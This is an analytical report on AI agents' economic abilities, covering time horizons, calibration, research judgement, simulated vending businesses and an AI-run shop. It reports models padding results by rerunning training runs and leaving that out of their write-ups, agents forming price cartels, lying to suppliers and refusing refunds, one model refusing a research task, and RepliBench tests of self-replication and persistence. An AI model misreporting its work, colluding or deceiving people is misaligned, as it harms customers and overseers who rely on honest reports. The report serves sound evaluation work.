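GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The leading models of late 2026 are newer still, so this benchmark is of little use for measuring their progress.

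An agent in business usually needs to be right more than half the time. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon for 80% success at roughly a quarter of the 50% horizon. It bases this on Ord's model of a constant risk of failure, but that model implies nearly a third. For a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the model gives 3.9 hours at 80% success and about 10 minutes at 99%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones. It has found that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability.

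Failures are also concentrated in particular tasks, which the average does not show. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Trying again would help only with the mixed group.

METR measured the horizon mostly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In other domains, it found similar exponential growth from different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole.

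On the Remote Labor Index, the time a project took a person did not predict how hard it was for AI, according to 新智元. This makes sense if agents fail because they lack a specific skill. An agent that cannot judge how a room looks will fail at both a two-hour and a forty-hour interior design project, but it may complete a very long programming job.

### The components of gaining resources

Few benchmarks directly test the skills an AI agent would need to acquire influence. RepliBench, published in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, is one that does. It tests the parts of an agent's ability to copy itself and keep running, such as obtaining resources and persisting on new computers. The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest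 versions of the tasks, this fell to 9 of the 20 groups.

Models did well at renting computing power from cloud providers, but struggled to pass companies' identity checks on new customers and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. An agent would need all of these skills to survive on its own, so strong scores on most groups of tasks overstated its chance of surviving. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is many generations old, though, and its weak scores are poor evidence about current models. Passing the identity checks also depends on more than skill, because they exist to exclude customers who cannot show a legal identity, and an agent may still lack one after its skills have improved.

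### One general ability, or many?

Strong models tend to be strong on most benchmarks, which looks like evidence against jaggedness. The Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this pattern. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it as a combined score from many benchmarks that places models on a single scale of general capability. In essence, it gives each model $m$ one capability number $C_m$, and gives each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $a_b$, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is

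$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The difference between a model's predicted and actual scores reflects particular strengths and weaknesses that a single capability number leaves out.

Those differences are modest among leading models. Lee calculates separate indices by domain in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, despite a lower overall index. According to Epoch AI, the highest overall score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, when developers introduced models that reason at length before answering. At that rate, the six points between GPT-6 Astra's two scores amount to about five months of progress.

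Results on GDPx, a newer benchmark, follow a similar pattern. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect AI to matter most, including finance, law and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering, so the overall ranking would mislead an owner choosing a model to write software.

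But a general factor across AI models is little evidence of whether they are jagged compared with people. Suppose every model were far better than people at mathematics and far worse at remembering past work, and each new model improved by the same amount at both. A single number would predict all the scores, and all the models would be equally jagged. The index would not show this jaggedness, because it compares models only with each other.

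The general index has a mixed record of predicting results on whole jobs. The table gives the index scores published in October and November 2026.

| Model | Epoch index | Remote Labor Index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 166 | no figure | 65% (October) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% | 65% (October) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | about 21% | no figure |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | close to 174 | no figure | 65% (November) |
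| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% | 82% (November) |

The index predicts performance well on freelance projects. Two models with the same index had about the same automation rate, and a model five points higher had nearly double that rate. The index is a poor predictor on Epoch's own tasks, where two models with an index close to 174 scored 17 points apart.

Comparing the two OpenAI models comes close to a test for a hard ceiling, in which strong skills improve while a weak one stays the same. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by about five points, but the score on Epoch's tasks did not change. If the two rounds are comparable, something the index hardly measures limited the second model's score. Anthropic's models improved on both measures over the same period, so it did not limit every developer's models. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from 11 tasks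 and two rounds a month apart.

### Are the weak areas catching up?

Many former weak spots have disappeared. Margondai and colleagues list unfamiliar puzzles as an area where people still have an advantage, citing scores under 5% for leading systems on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out in 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the next version in that series. Margondai and colleagues also say that models have repeatedly gone from well below experts to their level or above in one to two years. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7%.

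Models have also improved at longer tasks that reward planning. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months, the best models went from struggling to win the strategy game Slay the Spire at all to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. At the hardest difficulty, the models won at most 20% of runs, while top human players win an estimated 85%.

Progress in learning from experience is less clear. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (July 2026) introduced a test in which models repeatedly play Earthborne Rangers, a complicated board game, and found little evidence that they improved with practice. The same weakness would hurt a shopkeeper, who needs to learn from last month's unsold stock. The November models are newer than that result, so the weakness may have shrunk.

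Models have also lagged in judgement on open-ended work. In Epoch's October round, they did best at coding and data analysis and worst at tasks such as designing informative experiments. Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, used Fable 5.2 before its release and came to a similar view in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026). Mollick thinks the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that simple errors and made-up facts no longer explain the gaps, which makes them harder to describe. The gaps may also be harder to fix, because developers can more easily train a model against errors that a computer can recognise.

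The size of the gaps suggests how long a delay could last. Margondai and colleagues cite METR's estimate that time horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019. If an agent's horizon in some necessary skill is a hundred times shorter than its horizon in software, the weaker skill needs nearly seven doublings to reach software's current level. At the same rate, that would take almost four years, or less if the doubling has sped up, which is a long wait for a business but not a permanent cap.

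In early 2026, after AI had failed at every task Anson Ho took from his job as a researcher at Epoch AI, Ho forecast when it would succeed at some of them. The forecasts, published by Epoch AI, gave AI a 5% chance of writing a publishable article from supplied data by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance by about late 2028 or early 2029. Ho gave AI a 50% chance of being able to move a finished article from a document to the group's websites by mid-2028, only slightly earlier, even though most people would find that task far easier.

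### What the tests hand to the agent

An agent that scores well on a whole-job benchmark has still had help it would not get in the real world. The Remote Labor Index supplies a complete brief, all the necessary files and a client who has already decided what to buy. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involve three things a shop depends on: talking with the client, working in a team, and waiting for results that take time to appear, such as a website's higher search ranking.

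The index's "dollars earned" are the prices that people charged for the same projects, and no client paid an agent anything. The 358 recruited freelancers had done an average of 89 earlier jobs each, a record that could help persuade the next client to hire them. An equally skilled agent with no record would first have to earn clients' trust, and could lose it after delivering bad work a few times. In a benchmark, the agent gets the next project even if it failed the last one.

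Epoch's test gives the agent an employer and accounts, and METR's gives it a well-defined goal. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business, leaves more of the decisions to the agent, but its designers still choose the business and provide the starting money. High scores on these tests show that an agent could do valuable work if someone gave it the job, but not whether it could find the job, get permission to do it and keep the proceeds.

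## Tests of calibration and judgement

An agent with a job and some money must keep deciding how much to risk, which depends mainly on calibration, and what to risk it on, which depends mainly on judgement. People often name both skills as weak spots of AI agents. Calibration is fairly easy to measure, but judgement is harder, and tests of it give conflicting results.

### Measuring calibration

Suppose an agent gives each of $N$ events a probability $f_i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared error of the forecasts:

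$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i-o_i)^2$$

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration alone. It sorts the forecasts into $B$ groups of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its actual success rate:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}_b-\text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

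Here $n_b$ is the number of forecasts in group $b$. An ECE of 0.20 means confidence is off by 20 percentage points on average.

An agent that succeeds at 35% of its tasks and forecasts 35% for every one of them has a perfect ECE of 0, but its forecasts don't show which tasks it will fail. A third measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), tests whether forecasts separate successes from failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. An agent needs a high AUROC to choose which jobs to accept, and also a low ECE to decide how much to stake on them.

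### What overconfidence costs

The Kelly rule is a standard formula for how much to bet. It gives the share of one's funds that makes them grow fastest over many bets. For an even-money bet that wins with probability $p$, the share is $2p-1$. If the agent stakes a share $f$ each time, its typical balance after $n$ bets, as a multiple of the starting balance, is

$$W = (1+f)^{pn}\,(1-f)^{(1-p)n}$$

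Suppose an agent is skilled enough to win 55% of its bets. The table shows what happens over 100 bets if it follows the Kelly rule with different beliefs about its skill.

| Believed win rate | Share staked | Typical final balance | Mean final balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10% | 1.65 | 2.7 |
| 60% | 20% | 0.99 | 7.2 |
| 70% | 40% | 0.01 | 50 |

The calibrated agent typically ends with 1.65 times its starting money. An agent that is overconfident by five percentage points gets no growth, and one that is overconfident by 15 points typically loses 99% of its money, even though every bet is in its favour.

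The mean moves in the opposite direction because a few very lucky runs win enormous sums. About 13% of the agents that put the probability at 70% would make a profit. If ten of them competed with independent bets, there would be a 76% chance that at least one would make a profit and probably look brilliant.

Luck makes short trading contests between models hard to interpret. An agent with no skill wins 55 or more of 100 even bets 18% of the time, and it takes roughly 600 bets to distinguish a 55% win rate from a 50% one reasonably reliably. Trades in the same market also tend to gain or lose together, so 600 trades may amount to far fewer independent bets. Ranking by final balance favours entrants that took large risks and got lucky.

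Poor calibration is not strictly a cap here, because enough skill can overcome it, but it would still be extremely expensive. An agent that always overestimated its win rate by 15 points would typically stop losing money once its true rate reached about 68%. At that win rate, a calibrated agent would typically multiply its money more than 700 times over 100 bets.

This overconfidence may also be easy to work around. If the owner of the agent that estimates a 70% chance of winning forbids stakes above 5%, the agent's typical final balance is 1.46. The agent could also make its first hundred bets very small and correct its estimate after winning 55 instead of 70. Many human investors and founders are overconfident too, and a fixed limit is easier to impose on software than on a founder.

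### Agents' forecasts of their own success

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can predict how a task will turn out. Three models attempted 100 difficult programming tasks, each requiring changes to about four files. Separate copies of the same model then estimated the chance of success. Some saw only the task and the existing code, some saw the work in progress, and others saw the finished work but could not run it.

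| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the work | AUROC before the work | AUROC after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models were far too confident, and none was much better than chance at telling successes from failures. They seemed to do slightly worse at this when they saw the finished work, though the differences were not statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution distracts the model from how hard the task is.

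Drops in confidence during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. An agent that gave up whenever its confidence dropped would have abandoned tasks that were going to succeed as well as those that were going to fail.

Asking the models to look for bugs before forecasting cut the ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT-5.2 Codex and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. For the GPT model, this only lowered all the forecasts by about the same amount. A statistical correction based on past results did much better, with an ECE of 0.01. So a scaffold that keeps records can repair an agent's calibration without improving the model. However, the correction can't raise the AUROC because it leaves the forecasts in the same order, so an agent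 that learns it fails two thirds of its tasks would be no better at predicting which ones.

A second opinion from another model may not help much either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

These models are about a year old. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) reports a lower ECE of 0.19 for a later model, GPT-5.5, when it judged whether it could complete command-line tasks. After changes to the scaffold, the ECE was 0.14, but with only 46 forecasts the improvement could be chance. The comparison with 0.42 is also loose, because the tasks were different and an agent that succeeds more often has less room to be overconfident.

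Training can also improve calibration. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded agents for confidence that matched how whole tasks turned out, in a simulated household where the agent does chores by typing commands. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 without lowering the success rate. The trained agent could tell from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task, which an agent needs to do to decide when to stop and start again.

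*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that agents on long, specialised tasks overestimated their own scores on average. More information reduced the error, but more reasoning had almost no effect. The agents also rarely turned down help from a specialist model that was worse than they were, which is a problem for an agent trying to buy a skill it lacks.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) links overconfidence to financial loss more directly. Models were offered a series of contracts and chose which to accept, knowing that failure would cost them money. Their choices were sensible given their estimated chances of success, but those estimates were too high, so they accepted contracts they should have declined.

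After failing half the contracts in a run, the models still put their chance of success above 50%. Yet several of them, notably Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, became much more profitable, mostly because they accepted fewer contracts. They hardly improved at recognising which ones they could fulfil, so caution made up for some of their poor calibration. Because these models are old, the result is better evidence of how caution and calibration interact than of how confident current models are.

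### Choosing the next experiment

Judgement is broader than calibration because it includes deciding what to try. Much of the recent evidence is about judgement in research, where people call it "taste". *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of it, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results.

The benchmark has eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing data to train a language model on. The model being tested proposes an experiment in words. A second AI model, the same one in every run, writes the code, runs the experiment and reports the result. This separates judgement from programming skill. The first model then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours on one high-end AI chip or 120 hours have passed.

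Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the same tasks with the same coding assistant. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard. If that attempt needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model's multiplier was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months. Their final scores relative to the experts, regardless of computing time, have doubled only about every 15 months.

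This is strong evidence against the idea that AI models generally lack judgement. The interval is wide because results varied greatly between the eight tasks, but the test is demanding because it compares a model's typical run with the best human attempt. Opus 5.5's figure covers only seven tasks because the model refused the eighth. Jaffe and Sherburn treated this as missing data, which is reasonable for measuring ability, but a client who needed the eighth task done would count the refusal as a failure, though one of disposition.

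The experts were still better at judging whether a result was real or due to chance. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. This is close to a calibration problem, because it means being too sure of one lucky result. A model can therefore choose experiments well overall and still have a weakness that would matter a great deal in trading.

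Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. The models have closed about half the gap between a crude forecast, which assumes that each score will equal the previous one, and the best forecast that random variation allows. If the trend continues, they will close 90% of the gap by around October 2030, which is slow compared with the progress in choosing experiments.

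More thinking between experiments may improve a model's judgement. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning while its experiments ran, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping an experiment early. It used compute 1.38 times as efficiently as before, but the interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53%.

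### Judging proposals and picking questions

Models look much weaker when they have to judge an idea without trying it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. They based the test on the judgements of experienced researchers, who scored AI-written proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final 92 pairs of proposals are limited to those where the researchers felt strongly and the scores differed by at least two points out of five.

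The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that other researchers would agree with them on 77%. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leading models on other tests, scored near chance.

With 92 pairs, guessing would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of cases, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from luck. The human figure is also uncertain. It combines scores that different people gave to each proposal, while a more ordinary comparison gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs. The gap between models and people is probably real, but the test reveals little about which model is best or whether models are improving.

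The labels are opinions, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which projects succeeded, so a model could disagree with the researchers and be right. The researchers agreed only 53% of the time before Baig and colleagues introduced the discussions and kept only the strong opinions, which suggests that most people find this kind of judgement hard. Fable 5 did somewhat better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

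Two tests from November 2026 found similarly uneven results. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but not the specific approaches. However, because *IdeaTaste* scores proposals on how well they predict what researchers will do, a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of would score badly.

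### Inventing a training method

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested AI models on a whole research project instead of one decision. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Their work was compared with a method people had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method, and neither had internet access.

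On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. Adjusting for the extra time reduced the figure to 15%. The method also seemed to copy earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models made their results look better than they were. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

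This differs from the overconfidence in the programming tests. The transcripts show that both models recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, so better calibration alone would not have fixed the reports. Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. For someone funding the research, the effect is much the same, because a person has to check every result, which reduces the saving from using an agent.

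A shortage of ideas does not fully explain the failure either. Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised details of the human method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, but still fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 started to rebuild it but wrongly gave up after several disappointing experiments, although the method was known to work. Deciding when to persist is part of long-horizon judgement.

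Epoch set a very high standard, though. It picked a method that had already succeeded, and many human researchers would presumably fail to match it with 3,000 hours of computing. The TasteVal experts had to meet a much lower standard.

### Why the results differ

The tests differ in how soon and how clearly a model finds out that it was wrong.

| Test | What the model decides | Feedback before the final answer | Result |
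|---|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Which experiment to run next | A reliable score, usually within ten minutes of submitting a solution | 2.3 times the best expert's efficiency |
| Epoch's invention test | Which new method to develop | Scores from the model's own training runs, with random variation | At most 15% of the human method's gain |
| TASTE | Which proposal is better | None | 60% agreement, against about 77% for people |

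Jaffe and Sherburn tested the role of feedback by changing four of their tasks so that models no longer saw any scores or knew exactly how the scoring worked. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. This is the best available comparison because the underlying problems stayed the same. But with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant, and the experts never attempted the altered versions, on which their performance might have fallen just as much.

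Feedback is also unlikely to be the whole explanation. The models in Epoch's invention test could measure their progress and still failed. That test required something new, while most of the strong solutions in TasteVal combined existing methods. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' chosen solutions and found no part that was absent from the research literature. The experts' solutions had none either, so TasteVal could not have revealed a human advantage in invention. The scoring also matters, because TasteVal ranks final results on data that the model never sees, which makes it mostly pointless to keep trying for a high score by luck.

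Much of the work of gaining money or customers resembles one of these tests. An agent that sets prices or tests advertisements gets many quick results, and on this evidence it may already do such work as well as an expert. Choosing which business to start, or whom to trust with the accounts, is more like TASTE, because the result may take a year to arrive and other causes will have affected it by then. Even on shorter office tasks with a clear brief, no model in Hong's test met the standard for an employee.

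An agent can sometimes turn a slow decision into a faster one, for example by renting a market stall for a weekend before signing a long lease. Similarly, the models in the altered TasteVal tasks had no scores available and built their own tests in almost every run. Opus 4.5 mostly made its tests from its own training data, and these tests often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain.

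## Vending machines, a shop and a café run by AI

Running a shop involves some decisions with quick feedback, such as prices, and others with slow feedback, such as location. Andon Labs, the company behind Luna, has had AI agents make both kinds in a simulation, in offices, and in a shop and a café. The best agents make good money in the simulation, but the shop and the café have lost money.

### A simulated year

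Andon's founders, Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, built their first simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), to isolate one skill, staying coherent over a long run. They chose a vending machine because each part of the work is very simple, so an agent that handled the parts but failed over a long run was probably losing coherence. The models of early 2025 often did get worse as the run went on. Backlund and Petersson also pointed out that acquiring capital and managing resources have both harmful and helpful uses.

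Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the current version, which adds problems the lab had encountered with real machines. The agent starts with $500 and one machine in San Francisco, which costs $2 a day. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, and moves the goods from a storeroom to the machine when they arrive. Sales depend on factors such as price, weather, season and day of the week.

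Some suppliers quote absurd prices or deliver something other than what they promised, and even the honest ones bargain hard. Deliveries run late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The agent needs its tools for taking notes and setting reminders because a full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

An agent's score is its bank balance after a year, and unsold stock does not count. A run ends early if the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row. The fees total $730 a year, so an agent that sold nothing would go bankrupt.

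By mid-November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a short Chinese article on the results. The table lists that score with a selection of others, most of which Andon published in September. The last column compares each score with $63,000, Andon's estimate of what a good strategy would earn.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of $63,000 |
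|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 26% |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 9% |

Each score is the average of only five or six runs, and Andon reports a margin of about $2,100 either way for Opus 5's score. So the order in the middle of the table could easily be luck, but the gap between the top three and the rest is less likely to be.

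The balances don't include the cost of running the models. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of a simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra, $476 for Opus 5.5 and $104 for GPT-6 Sol. All three would still have made a healthy profit after these costs.

### Where the $63,000 comes from

Andon took the most profitable product that models had found in early runs and assumed a good negotiator could buy it at half price. It allowed about 60 days to work out from the sales data how best to stock the machine. On these assumptions, the machine would make $206 a day for the remaining 302 days, or roughly $63,000.

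Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, a brief guide to the test, uses this figure to represent skilled human performance, and the top models reach only a small fraction of it. But the figure is a calculation that depends heavily on the half-price assumption. A person who actually spent a simulated year emailing wholesalers might do much worse. The estimate is better read as evidence that much more money can be made in the simulation than the models make, and that staying coherent for a year isn't enough to make it.

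The best score shows no sign yet of a ceiling. It has risen by about $822 a month, close to a straight line. At that rate the leading model would reach $63,000 in a little under five years, though a year or so of results is a poor guide to the next five. The trend also doesn't show whether a weak skill matters less than expected or developers have been improving it along with everything else.

Andon Labs found that the best models all kept using their tools at a steady rate all year and bought cheaply, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers. As models have become more coherent, buying may have become the skill that most limits their results.

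### A strong model in twelfth place

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest published score on the Remote Labor Index and is level with the best models on Epoch's general index. But it came twelfth at running a vending machine, behind Claude Opus 4.7, which is several generations older.

Suspicion seems to be part of the reason. 新智元 reports that Andon found Fable 5.2 had recognised the simulation and recalled the paper about it, including that every product has a reference price and a basic level of sales. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and a customer's complaint for part of the test. It wasn't entirely wrong, since the benchmark does include suppliers that cheat or fail. But it placed only small orders, which kept it from getting wholesale prices.

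Fable 5.2 also bargained weakly, paid about 40% more for the same goods, and had trouble remembering things. Andon attributes only part of the low score to caution. The higher prices alone could explain a lot of the low score. Suppose a bottle of water sells for $2.15. An agent that buys it for $1.07 makes a profit of $1.08. If it paid 40% more for the bottle, about $1.50, its profit would fall by 40% to $0.65.

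The reason a strong general model does badly in the simulation helps predict whether it would run a real business badly. Extreme caution about a suspected test is a disposition, and it might disappear in a real business, where a supplier's bankruptcy would not be part of a test. Poor bargaining and poor memory would probably remain. The final balance can't separate these causes, which is a known weakness of such tests, so *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark with vending machines at several sites, scores parts of the operation separately.

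The Claude results also come close to testing whether a weak skill imposes a hard limit. From Opus 4.7 to Opus 5.5, the models improved at many other kinds of work, but their vending income stayed roughly flat. OpenAI's models improved at both vending and other work, so whatever held the Claude models back isn't common to all strong models.

### Competition, lies and refunds

In a competitive version, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. The agents can email and trade with one another and undercut each other's prices, but each is scored on its own balance.

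Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 competed in a contest that Andon described in July 2026. The Ukrainian article *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that all three were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote to the simulated management to demand a fine or a disqualification. The management sent every complainant the same noncommittal reply and never stepped in.

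Andon Labs found that Opus 5 itself proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the contest, but on Andon's leaderboard that is its average from runs without rivals.

The models that Andon tested in September didn't form cartels. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it did lie to suppliers. In one run, it was paying $1.35 per soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00. It then told a second supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the second supplier matched that price, which cut the cost of its sodas by about a quarter. Andon counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time or its reasoning shows that it made the number up,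 so memory errors don't count.

Lying can therefore raise a score, but a model can score well without it. GPT-6 Astra never lied and finished ahead of every model in Andon's September comparison. Grok 4.7 misbehaved in more ways than Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol, including by refusing most refunds, and earned about a third less than GPT-6 Astra.

Harsh conduct would probably be less profitable outside the simulation. Andon's list of what drives sales includes price and weather but not reputation, so an agent that withholds a refund seems to lose nothing later. Real customers can stop coming and write angry reviews, suppliers talk to each other, and price-fixing is illegal in most countries. An agent that made money this way in a real business could lose access and goodwill, which also count as influence.

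The models also made less money in the arena, where they had competitors. GPT-6 Sol's average fell from $14,428 alone to $10,530, a drop of 27%. Grok 4.7's fell by 25% and Opus 5.5's by 12%. These figures are rough because there were only four arena games, but the drop is relevant because most real shops have competitors nearby.

### The office machines

Andon and Anthropic first tried the idea with real customers in 2025, in Anthropic's office. Willison's *Project Vend* describes how Claude 3.7 Sonnet, under the name Claudius, controlled the stock and prices of a small vending machine. It could search the web, keep notes and talk to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Its instructions were to make a profit and to avoid ordering much more than the machine could hold.

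Claudius lost money. It sold some goods below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked for them. The model behind Claudius is far out of date, and the experiment is mainly useful as a baseline for judging later progress.

By August 2025 Andon Labs had seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. The agents made all the business decisions, but they couldn't restock the machines themselves, so they asked Andon to do it for a fee.

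Petersson told Fortune (2026) in June 2026 that people could hardly run the office vending machine better than the agents did. If that is right, the weaknesses that made Claudius fail lasted about a year. During that year, Anthropic and Andon also ran a second phase with a better scaffold. But Petersson has an interest in promoting AI-run organisations, and his remark is an impression that had no human-run machine as a comparison.

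An office vending machine is also an unusually easy business to run. Its customers walk past every day and have few alternatives, while a shop on a street has to attract strangers. The office customers can also tell the agent on Slack exactly what they want, so it hardly has to guess at demand.

### Luna's shop

Andon Market opened in April 2026 in Cow Hollow, an expensive district of San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that Andon gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted that the store would be profitable within three months. The founders thought this unlikely, and the store did not become profitable in that time.

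The fall to about $60,000 by September is hard to interpret without knowing whether Luna's account covers the rent, which is $7,500 a month, or about $37,500 over the first five months. If it does, rent explains nearly all of the loss, and the shop came close to covering its other costs. If Andon pays the rent separately, the shop lost almost twice as much as the balance suggests. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) reported that the shop had funding for rent and operations for three years, so it can survive losses that would close an ordinary shop.

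Luna handles many tasks competently. In one week, according to *On Running a Real Business*, it arranged orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, agreed to sell artists' work on commission, and changed the staff schedule, all without human approval. When a checkout tool broke, Luna asked the people it calls its Board for help.

Luna has had more trouble keeping its decisions consistent over time. One worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a policy that applied but had forgotten it, and Stan reported that Luna needed a reminder of its own rules before it recommended dismissal. A human manager might also put off a difficult conversation that long, but would be less likely to forget having written the policy.

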